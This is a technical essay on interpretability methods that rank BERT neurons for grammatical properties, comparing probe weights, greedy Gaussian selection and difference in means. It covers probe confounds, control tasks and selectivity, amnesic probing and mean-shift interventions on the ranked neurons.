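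The pattern is also linear. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with three neurons, $s_1+d$, $s_2-d$ and $d$, in which the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The label depends on the signals in the first two neurons, but each neuron has the same average in both classes, so all three have zero covariance with the label. For such cases, they approximate a non-linear classifier with a linear one near a single input and convert the linear classifier's weights into a pattern. This correctly gives the suppressor $d$ a score of zero, but it produces a separate ranking for each input.

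A penalty sweep takes a few more training runs but gives more information than any single list. Measuring $\lambda/n$ in units of the average variance per neuron, as Sadeghi and Becker do, makes settings from different models roughly comparable. As the penalty increases, suppressors start high in the ranking and fall, while copies of a strong signal start low and rise. A neuron whose weight comes from low-variance directions tends to drop out under even a small penalty. A neuron that stays near the top throughout is a better candidate than one that appears at a single setting, though the network may still not use it. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of an intervention, which is possible only for researchers who can run one.

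Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of keeping only neurons that both influence the classifier and are statistically related to the label on their own. In practice, this means reporting each neuron's difference in means beside its weight, along with a test that also detects differences in spread. In the example, $x_2$ would have a weight of −1 beside a difference of zero, so readers would not mistake it for a plural neuron.

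### Are the weights wrong?

A defender of weight rankings can argue that nothing went wrong in these examples, because the weights describe exactly how the probe computes its output. The probe uses $x_2$ and does worse without it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that "importance" can mean either influence on a model's decision or statistical relation to the target, and that the first is useful for purposes such as debugging. If the aim is the smallest probe that still detects plurals, for instance to run alongside the network with little compute, then the suppressor belongs in the top-$k$ set, and ranking by the pattern would wrongly exclude it.

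The absolute weight is a poor measure even of a neuron's influence on the probe, because the neuron's contribution is its weight times its activation and so depends on how much the neuron varies. Something similar holds for a network's own weights. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and estimated each hidden neuron's contribution by removing neurons in many combinations. In networks with just enough neurons for the task and no regularisation, the contributions had almost no correlation with the size of the neurons' weights. With an L1 penalty, the correlation was high.

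The bigger difficulty is that a probe's weights describe the probe, and they also describe BERT only if BERT's later layers read the activations in a similar way. If a hospital's risk model puts weight on a patient's age only to correct a blood-pressure reading, an auditor may want to know, because the hospital uses that model to make decisions. Researchers, by contrast, usually discard a probe after using it to rank neurons.

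The suppressor $x_2$ might sometimes be part of the model's mechanism. The next layer could itself compute $x_1-x_2$ to get a clean signal for number. Editing $x_2$ would then change the predicted word, and a researcher who relied on its pattern score of zero would have wrongly dismissed it. Neither the weights nor the pattern can show whether this happens, because both are computed from recorded activations and labels, which are the same whether or not a later layer performs the subtraction. Testing it requires changing $x_2$ and running the rest of the network.

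## Scoring a ranking without scoring the probe

Researchers usually score a ranking by the accuracy of a probe retrained on its top $k$ neurons. Antverg and Belinkov call this a pitfall because the same probe usually produces the ranking and scores it. The accuracy then depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe, and their effects can't be separated using accuracy alone.

Suppose one group ranks BERT's neurons for grammatical number with probe P and gets list X, while another group uses probe Q and gets list Y. Each group retrains its own probe on its own top ten neurons. The first reports 86% and the second 90%, so list Y looks better. Then somebody runs the two missing combinations:

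| | List X | List Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probe P | 86% | 82% |
| Probe Q | 94% | 90% |

List X is four points better with either probe. The published comparison hid this because probe Q is eight points better than probe P on either list:

$$90-86=\underbrace{(94-86)}_{\text{better probe}}+\underbrace{(90-94)}_{\text{worse list}} .$$

### Seven lists, two probes

Antverg and Belinkov ran all the combinations on multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a 2019 model also trained on many languages. Both models have 768 neurons per layer. The text came from treebanks (collections of sentences that linguists have annotated) in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. The 13 attributes were animacy, aspect, case, definiteness, gender, mood, number, part of speech, person, polarity, possession, tense and voice. Not every language marks every attribute, so using layers 2,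 7 and 12 of each model gave 156 configurations, such as Spanish gender at layer 2.

In each configuration they ranked the neurons by probe weights, by the greedy Gaussian rule and by difference in means. They added the reverse of each ranking and one random order, then scored all seven lists with two probes, a linear one and the Gaussian classifier that the greedy rule uses. Scoring every list at every size from 1 to 150 neurons in all 156 configurations gives $7\times2\times150\times156=327{,}600$ accuracy figures per model.

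In almost half of the configurations, such as Bulgarian definiteness at layer 7, the results were as expected, with every ranking beating the random list, which in turn beat every reversed ranking.

The other configurations followed two stranger patterns. In one, seen for Hindi part of speech at layer 12, the Gaussian probe was so strong that beyond some number of neurons it beat the linear probe using its own list, even when the Gaussian probe used a random or reversed list. Anyone who compared only those two accuracies would conclude that random neurons are better than the neurons ranked highest by weight. In the opposite pattern, the Gaussian probe failed early, and the linear probe with a random or reversed list beat the Gaussian probe with its own best neurons. Antverg and Belinkov illustrate this with Russian animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) at layer 2.

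They clustered the configurations with an algorithm set to find three groups, so the number three is partly their choice. XLM-R gave very similar results, and most configurations followed the same pattern in both models.

The results are more reassuring when the probe stays fixed. Across the configurations, each probe was significantly more accurate with a ranking in its proper order than with the random list, and significantly less accurate with a reversed ranking. So all three rules tend to put informative neurons above uninformative ones. But the usual score cannot support a comparison between two rules that each come with their own probe.

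### Why the Gaussian probe does well on bad lists

The Gaussian probe fits far more parameters than a linear probe. With $k$ neurons, a linear probe fits $k$ weights and a constant for each label, while the Gaussian probe fits $k$ means and $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances. With ten neurons, that is 11 parameters per label for the linear probe and 65 for the Gaussian; with 150 neurons, it is 151 and 11,475. The Gaussian probe's boundary between two labels can also curve, even closing into an ellipse around a small cluster of activations, such as those of one frequent word.

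This flexibility helps a probe that learns the labels of particular words. Part of speech is the clearest case, because pronouns, determiners and other function words form small closed sets that recur often. A probe that recognises "the" and "she" from almost any neurons will label a good share of the text correctly, whether or not those neurons encode part of speech. Most part-of-speech configurations followed the pattern in which the Gaussian probe wins with bad lists.

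The significance tests show the same pattern. At ten neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe with six of the seven lists. At 50 and at 150 neurons, it was significantly more accurate with five: its own list and four that no one would choose (the random list and the three reversed lists).

### Control tasks and selectivity

Antverg and Belinkov measured how much a probe can memorise by using control tasks, a method from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task keeps the words and the set of labels but gives each word type a random label, which is the same wherever the word occurs. For grammatical number, random labelling might make "dog" plural, "dogs" plural and "table" singular. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them from its training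 examples, using whatever the activations reveal about which word is present. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Suppose that 80% of the nouns in the test set also occurred in the training set. A probe that remembers every training word gets those 80% right on the control task and half of the others by guessing, so it can reach 90%. In general the ceiling is $s+(1-s)c$, where $s$ is the share of test words seen in training and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Now suppose two probes get these scores with the same ten neurons:

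| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 94% | 84% | 10 points |
| Linear | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

The Gaussian probe is two points more accurate on grammatical number, but it can also learn arbitrary labels for most of the words it has seen, so its lead is weak evidence about what the ten neurons encode. This low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did.

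Hewitt and Liang's numbers come from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, and from English part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. An MLP probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer.

| Probe | Input | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
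| MLP, 10 hidden units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but more than 20 points less selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even the linear probe learns random labels for 71% of the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that presents the paper, compares probing to classifying a camera's photographs with a neural network, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

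The same probe's selectivity differs by more than five points between the two ELMo layers, because word identity is easier to read from the first layer than from the second. The choice of neurons can matter in the same way, since a list can consist of neurons that identify frequent words. Antverg and Belinkov therefore oversimplify when they describe memorisation as a trait of the classifier and not of the ranking. A researcher should compute selectivity for every combination of list and probe, and at every list size $k$, because the capacity to memorise grows with $k$.

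In all 156 configurations and with every list, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe beyond some number of neurons. This is good evidence that the Gaussian probe can memorise more. Together with the part-of-speech results, it makes memorising the most likely explanation for the Gaussian probe's success with random and reversed lists.

### What selectivity misses

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. The word "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The control task is therefore little like natural language, since the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for new words. On this view, the real and control tasks differ in more than whether the network could have learned the answer,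 so the difference between the two accuracies is hard to interpret. The objection is strongest for properties that depend on context. English number is nearly fixed for each word form, so its control task is a fairer match.

A second problem appears in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model by prompting it instead of training a classifier on its activations. This method reached about 94.3% on part of speech and 74.5% on the control task. The gap between these scores would make it the least selective of the probes compared, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe.

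*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative score, description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if its final accuracy is high, so the score directly penalises memorising. The paper argues that this measure, unlike accuracy with selectivity, does not require tuning the probe.

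Despite these criticisms, selectivity is still useful here for the narrower task of comparing two probes on the same neurons and the same words. Subtracting control accuracy does not measure how much grammatical information a neuron contains.

The control has to match the shortcut a probe could take, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will help the model succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position, and a control with random labels per word would miss this. The paper therefore uses one control that gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another that shuffles the real labels among those states. Measured against the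 shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

### Where the Gaussian probe collapses

The linear probe's accuracy behaves much the same way across configurations. The Gaussian probe's accuracy sometimes peaks with a few neurons and then falls as more are added, in some cases below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already traced such declines to neurons whose activations are not normally distributed.

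An invented case shows how severe this can be. Let 80% of nouns be inanimate and 20% animate. Take ten neurons whose activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every noun, except that each neuron jumps to +30 or −30 on a random 1% of inanimate nouns. The variance for inanimate nouns is then $0.99\times1+0.01\times900\approx10$, against 1 for animate nouns. The Gaussian probe fits a wide normal curve to the inanimate nouns and a narrow one to the animate nouns. Near zero, where nearly all activations lie, the narrow curve is higher. For a noun with no jumps, the log-odds in favour of "animate" are

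$$\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.8}+10\times\tfrac12\ln 10-0.45\sum_{j=1}^{10}x_j^2\;\approx\;-1.4+11.5-0.45\sum_{j=1}^{10} x_j^2 .$$

The sum of squares averages 10, so the typical result is about 5.6, or odds of 270 to 1 for "animate". The probe labels almost every noun as animate, except for roughly 10% of inanimate nouns, which have a jump somewhere, and it is right about 28% of the time. A linear probe finds no difference in averages, so it predicts "inanimate" for every noun and is right 80% of the time.

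With one such neuron, the error of $\tfrac12\ln10\approx1.15$ would still be smaller than the 1.4 from the 80-20 split. The errors add up over neurons, so accuracy can fall as the list grows. A ranking scored by this probe would look worse at $k=10$ than at $k=1$, and a reader could easily blame the ranking for the probe's errors.

### Which list wins depends on the probe

We can compare the ranking rules properly if we hold the probe fixed and change only the list of neurons. Antverg and Belinkov compared them this way using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare two methods case by case over all the configurations. The table shows which ranking was significantly more accurate than both of the others at each size.

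| Neurons | Best list with the linear probe | Best list with the Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Greedy Gaussian | Greedy Gaussian |
| 50 | Weights | Greedy Gaussian |
| 150 | Weights | Greedy Gaussian |

At 50 neurons, the Gaussian ranking comes first when each list is scored with its own probe, as is usual, but the weight ranking comes first when a linear probe scores both lists. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian ranking is better for small sets and the weight ranking for large ones. The conclusion about small sets is well supported, because both probes agree at ten neurons, but the one about large sets holds only for the linear probe. The results are probably also less certain than the tests suggest, because the 156 cases include the same language and attribute at three layers and so are not independent.

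At ten neurons, a linear probe does better with a list made by a different kind of classifier than with a list made from its own weights. This can happen because the weight ranking comes from a probe that sees all 768 neurons at once. Its largest weights can belong to neurons, such as suppressors, that are useful only with partners further down the list, and cutting the list at ten removes those partners. The greedy rule picks each neuron to complement those already in the set, so its first ten work together. At ten neurons, both probes were also more accurate with the difference-in-means list than with the weight list.

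Antverg and Belinkov offer two reasons why the greedy list then falls behind for the linear probe. First, the search covers a smaller share of the possible sets of neurons as the list grows. It tries every single neuron, but only 767 of the 294,528 possible pairs. Second, it skips informative neurons that a linear probe could use, because their activations are far from normally distributed and adding them does not improve the Gaussian classifier.

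### How well random neurons do

Fan and colleagues ran a simpler check in 2023. Using BERT, they trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of 20 part-of-speech tags, with equal numbers of words inside and outside the tag, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. They scored every list with the same linear classifier, trained without a penalty, and averaged the accuracies over all tags and layers. Lasso and Ridge rank neurons by their weights in probes trained with an L1 and an L2 penalty, respectively, and IoU ranks them by comparing where each neuron is "on" with where the tag occurs.

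| Neurons in the list | Random neurons | Difference in means | IoU | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 70 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Thirty random neurons out of 768 reach an accuracy of 0.81, and a hundred reach 0.92. A ranking whose top 100 neurons reach 0.92 is therefore no better than a random choice, even though 0.92 is well above 0.50. The gap in accuracy between the best ranking and the random neurons narrows from 14 points at 30 neurons to six at 100, but the random neurons make about four times as many errors as Ridge at both sizes.

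Fan and colleagues conclude that the classifier can memorise the task, since random neurons do so well, and that it favours rankings from similar classifiers, since Lasso and Ridge come from linear classifiers. The evidence for the second conclusion comes mostly from Ridge, because Lasso is only a point ahead of the difference in means at 30 and 50 neurons and level with it at 70 and 100.

Another possible explanation for the first claim is that part of speech is spread across so many neurons that almost any 100 of them encode it. The table includes no control task, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The choice of tags does allow memorising. Fan and colleagues dropped tags with fewer than 200 examples, but this keeps the tag TO, which has 1,177. In English that tag covers only the word "to", so a probe for it needs only to recognise that word. Antverg and Belinkov followed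 Torroba Hennigen and colleagues in dropping labels with fewer than 100 different words, and found that this made memorising harder.

### A procedure for scoring a list

1. Split the data into three parts. Fit the probe on one, choose the neurons and penalties on another, and measure accuracy on the last, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did. If 768 neurons carry no information and we test each on the same 200 words, the best will still score about 61% by luck, and it will fall back to 50% on new words. Where possible, put different words in the three parts as well as different sentences, so that remembering a word does not help.
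2. Score every list with at least two probes of different kinds, and at several sizes, including small ones. Rankings differ most at small $k$.
3. Include the reversed list and many random lists of the same size. A single random list can be lucky, and the spread over 20 or 30 of them shows how large a gap has to be before it counts. If a reversed list scores as well as the original, either the order carries no information or the probe is doing the work.
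4. Run a control task for every combination of list, probe and size, with the same penalty as the real probe, and report selectivity next to accuracy.
5. Report the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got slightly over 65% on Latin, averaged over attributes, which sounds respectable until one learns that guessing also gives 65%.

They also used a measure that can hide a failing probe. Their lower-bound accuracy for a set of neurons is the highest accuracy that any subset of it reached. If a probe gets 85% with ten neurons and 70% with fifty, the measure gives 85% at both sizes. This is reasonable for estimating how much information the fifty neurons hold, since extra neurons cannot remove any. The plain accuracy curve is more useful for judging a probe because it shows the drop, which is a sign that the probe is failing.

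The extra work is modest for a single property at one layer. Scoring seven lists with two probes at five sizes gives 70 scores, and adding a control task doubles that to 140. The Gaussian probe needs only one fit per task to cover every list and size, so only the linear probe needs a separate training run for each score.

### There is no neutral probe

A fair objection is that an outside probe only replaces one bias with another. A linear outside probe misses neurons whose average is the same for every label but whose spread differs, and it may favour rankings that come from linear weights. A Gaussian outside probe underrates neurons with non-Gaussian distributions. No known classifier extracts all the information in a set of neurons without adding any of its own, and more flexible classifiers can memorise more.

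I think the objection is correct, and that it changes what to claim more than what to do. No probe can establish that ten neurons are the best for number, but an experiment can show whether a linear classifier predicts number better from them than from the ten that the other rule chose. If a second, quite different probe agrees, as it did at ten neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's study, the comparison no longer depends on one classifier. If the two disagree, as they did at 50, the accurate conclusion is that the order of the rules depends on the probe.

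Crossing rankings with probes also makes it possible to compare the probes themselves. Antverg and Belinkov used the difference-in-means list for this because it doesn't come from a classifier and so favors neither probe. On that list, the Gaussian probe was significantly better at ten neurons and the linear probe at 150. A list can also be scored without a probe. Fan and colleagues measured how far rankings agree with one another, and Antverg and Belinkov edited the chosen neurons and observed the model's output. Those methods have biases too.

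### Newer models

The crossed experiment is now five years old and covers only grammatical attributes in two models from 2018 and 2019, each with 768 neurons per layer. Fan and colleagues added RoBERTa, a model of the same size and generation, in 2023, but their accuracy table covers only BERT. Researchers have since applied parts of the procedure to larger models.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the random-neuron test in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They used six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with one to nine billion parameters, and trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector and raised an L1 penalty until only 0.5%, 0.1%, 0.05% or 0.01% of the weights were nonzero. Then they trained a fresh probe with an L2 penalty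 on the remaining neurons and, for comparison, on random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws. The final test used sentences from separate benchmarks built by linguists, so the neurons were selected and scored on different data.

Random sets again did well, and the chosen neurons' advantage grew as the sets shrank, down to about ten neurons. The pattern in Fan and colleagues' table therefore also holds for modern models and for a property of whole sentences. Fan and colleagues attributed the random sets' success to the classifier's ability to memorise, while this team attributed it to a signal spread over most layers. Memorising individual words is a less likely explanation here, because the probe had to generalise from artificial grammatical errors to real ones. The random sets matched the chosen ones in size but came from all layers, so part of the chosen neurons' advantage may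 come from being in better layers. The test also used only one selection rule and one kind of probe, so it cannot show whether another probe would have reversed the result.

Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging with the original recipe, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters, and used selectivity instead of raw accuracy throughout. For properties of word pairs and triples, they gave each pair or triple its own random label. They probed whole layers and did not rank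 neurons. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) does select neurons. It uses the latent-variable successor to the Gaussian probe, which avoids the assumption that caused the collapses above, that activations are normally distributed.

None of these newer studies is known to have repeated the test of every ranking with every probe. It is an open question whether the order of the rules at 10, 50 and 150 neurons is the same in a model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and those three counts should not be carried over as thresholds.

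## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

A set of neurons can score well on every test of probe accuracy and still have no effect on what the network does, because later layers may ignore those neurons. Antverg and Belinkov count this as the second pitfall of the usual method, which judges a ranking by what a probe can decode, although researchers often want to know what the network uses. To find out, they have to change the neurons' activations and run the rest of the network.

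### Information without a use

Researchers can deliberately train a network that holds information it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network tell an implication from a contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

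Probes then recovered tense almost equally well from networks trained on past-tense pairs and networks trained on ordinary pairs. For one recurrent network, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The same experiment also covered subject number and object number. Across four kinds of network and all three properties, probes on networks that could not have used the property scored at most 2.6 points lower than probes on the ordinary networks. Memorised words cannot explain this, because the probe's training and test sets contained different target words.

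Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors at the input. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the same type of network. Transformers can also carry unused information because whatever an early layer adds stays in the hidden state unless a later layer cancels it.

### Amnesic probing

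Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They removed a property from BERT's hidden states and measured how well BERT still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe on it and deleted the direction that the probe relied on. For a property with two labels, and with $w$ for the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, each hidden state becomes

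$$h'=h-(w^\top h)\,w .$$

The new state has no component along $w$, so that probe now gives every word the same answer. A new probe may still succeed using another direction, so they trained one on the cleaned states, projected again, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned states to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting directions can do damage whatever they encode. As a control, the team deleted the same number of random directions.

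| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | Property deleted | Random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
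| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. In examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". A probe identifies phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than guessing, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions.

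The team also reports that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal. That test covered six properties, too few to detect anything but a nearly perfect correlation. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because it clearly shows a decodable property that the network does not need at that point.

This experiment removed phrase-boundary information after BERT's last layer, and BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its task was mostly to reproduce that word. When the word was masked, the same deletion lowered performance by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, slightly more than deleting random directions did. Among earlier layers, deletion did the most harm around layers 5 to 7. BERT has probably already used phrase boundaries by the end of its last layer, so the probe reads what is left over. A claim that a network uses some neurons should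 therefore specify the layer and the kind of output.

Removal can also take away more than the property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments. In their rerun, the original method needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations from a vector with 768 coordinates. Removing that many random directions erases the whole vector, so the control left 4.7% accuracy, compared with 8.7% after the real removal, and the comparison was useless. The control also did more damage than the real removal for a set of 45 detailed part-of-speech tags.

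They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per label, calculated from the class averages. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, this reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while deleting 12 random directions reduced it by 0.1 points. So BERT does use part of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the original 32 points.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, but a method that deletes too much makes that result more convincing. If even this deletion does no harm, the word-prediction layer did not need the information, at least in any form that a linear probe can read.

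### Changing the neurons on a list

Each direction that amnesic probing deletes usually involves all 768 neurons, so the method does not test a list of ten. Antverg and Belinkov tested individual neurons instead. They took the three lists they had already scored with probes (from probe weights, from the greedy Gaussian rule and from the difference in means) and changed the top $k$ neurons of each list at layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT. They made the change for every word in a sentence that had the property, then recorded which word the network predicted. They chose English, Spanish and French because they needed software that could analyse the grammar of the predicted words.

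Setting about 400 of the 768 neurons to zero at layer 2 left the output unchanged in most cases, as did setting 200 to 300 to zero at layers 7 and 12. With more neurons zeroed, the network mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if", and after 600 to 700 it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. The three rankings did not clearly differ, and in some cases neurons from the bottom of a ranking gave better results than those from the top.

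Zeroing a neuron could have little effect because it removes evidence for one property without adding evidence for the opposite one. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on present-tense verbs and −1 on past-tense verbs. Setting it to zero on the verb "makes" removes one piece of evidence for the present tense, but the remaining neurons still supply plenty, partly because many of them carry the same information. Zeroing can also make neurons seem more important than they are. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that zeroing 12 neurons cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions had almost no effect.

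The mean-shift edit supplies evidence for the other label. Let $q(z)$ be the average activation vector of words with label $z$. To turn a word with label $z$ into one with label $z'$, Antverg and Belinkov changed each neuron $j$ on the list to

$$h_j+\alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\big),$$

where the coefficient $\alpha_j$ is largest for the neuron at the top of the list and falls to 0 for the last one. After trying maximum values from 1 to 12, they settled on 8. In the example above, the edit would take the top neuron from 1 to $1+8\times(-2)=-15$, far past the past-tense average of −1.

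We learn little about tense from an edit that only damages the network. Antverg and Belinkov therefore counted the predictions that kept the right lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but had the wrong value of the property. If an edit for tense turns "makes" into "made", the prediction counts, but "make" or "prepared" would not. *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier version of the study, gives the examples of "using" and "think" turning into "used" and "thought".

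The mean-shift edit had a much stronger effect than zeroing. When it was applied to the top 50 neurons in the difference-in-means list for Spanish gender at layer 2, 37% of predictions had the right lemma but the wrong gender, and 49% were wrong in any way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave 0% and 1%.

As the list grows, the share of predictions with the right lemma but the wrong value rises and then levels off. The table gives the share at which it levels off for multilingual BERT, with the number of edited neurons in brackets.

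| Property and layer | Weights | Greedy Gaussian | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 0.39 (60) | 0.26 (150) | 0.38 (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 0.37 (50) | 0.34 (70) | 0.34 (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) | 0.37 (50) |
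| English number, layer 2 | 0.04 (70) | 0.02 (60) | 0.06 (90) |

Of the 24 combinations of language, property and layer, the difference-in-means list had the highest share in 19 and the weight list in the other five. The Gaussian list was last or tied for last in 22. In XLM-R, the Gaussian list was last in all 24, while the difference-in-means list led in 11, the weight list led in eight, and those two tied in five.

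These results nearly reverse the order from the probing experiments, where the Gaussian list came first at ten neurons and the difference in means usually came last. The reversal is less complete for the Gaussian list than it looks, because the effect of the edits levels off at 30 to 170 neurons, and with a linear probe that list no longer led at 50.

Antverg and Belinkov take the Gaussian list's poor result as further evidence that its success in probing came from a classifier that memorises. Memorisation cannot fully explain that success, since the more selective linear probe also did better with that list at ten neurons. Another possible reason for the list's poor result is the edit.

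### The edit favours one of the lists

The difference-in-means ranking and the mean-shift edit use the same quantity. Write $g_j=q_j(z')-q_j(z)$ for the gap between neuron $j$'s two class averages. With two labels, the ranking sorts neurons by $|g_j|$. The edit moves neuron $j$ by $\alpha_j g_j$. If $\pi(i)$ is the neuron in position $i$ of some list of $k$ neurons, the edit changes the activations by a total of

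$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\lvert g_{\pi(i)}\rvert,\qquad \alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots\ge\alpha_k=0 .$$

Replacing a neuron on the list with one that has a larger gap never reduces this sum. Putting two neurons into descending order of gap never reduces it either, because the larger gap then gets the larger coefficient. So the sum is greatest for the $k$ neurons with the largest gaps, in descending order, which is the difference-in-means list. The same argument works for the sum of squares. By construction, no other list of $k$ neurons gets a larger edit.

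For example, suppose three neurons have gaps of 2, 1 and 0, and the edit assigns coefficients of 8, 4 and 0 in rank order. With the difference-in-means ranking, the edit moves the activations by a total of $8\times2+4\times1=20$. If the neuron with no gap is a suppressor, and a weight ranking puts it first, followed by the other two in the same order, the total is $8\times0+4\times2=8$. This edit never moves the suppressor, so it could not reveal whether the later layers use it.

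The Gaussian list is at a disadvantage for the same reason. The edit does not move any neuron that the greedy rule selected only for a difference in spread. The rule also skips near-copies, so editing the neurons on its list leaves the other copies of the signal in place.

Larger edits would produce more errors of every kind, whichever neurons they changed, so the edit's size may also explain why the difference-in-means list caused the most errors of other kinds. Antverg and Belinkov instead take these errors as a sign that the list includes neurons the network uses for other properties.

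This objection is an inference from the two formulas. Antverg and Belinkov do not discuss the link between them or report how large the edits were, and there seems to be no published reply. The objection holds exactly only for properties with two labels. With more labels, the ranking adds up the gaps over all pairs of labels while each edit uses a single pair, so highly ranked neurons still tend to get large edits, but not necessarily the largest.

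Nor does a larger edit always have a larger effect. For small changes, the effect on a word's score is roughly

$$\sum_j s_j\,\alpha_j\,g_j ,$$

where $s_j$ measures how sensitive the score is to neuron $j$. A small change to a neuron that the later layers read closely can matter more than a large change to one they ignore. For English tense at layer 7 of XLM-R, the weight list reached 0.34 with 50 neurons, and the difference-in-means list reached only 0.09 with 60. For French tense at layer 2 of a French-only model, the figures were 0.36 and 0.13, although the difference-in-means list levelled off at ten neurons there and the weight list at 30.

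If the weight list outperforms the difference-in-means list using no more neurons, that is good evidence that it contains neurons the network relies on, because its edit is smaller. When the difference-in-means list does better, the cause may be either better neurons or a larger edit. Comparisons with random and reversed lists have the same weakness. Antverg and Belinkov found that reversed lists had no effect on the output, but a reversed difference-in-means list starts with the neurons that the edit changes least.

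Counting the outputs with the right lemma and the wrong value does not solve this problem. The count excludes edits that merely break the network, but a longer step towards the past-tense average should also produce more past-tense verbs, up to a point.

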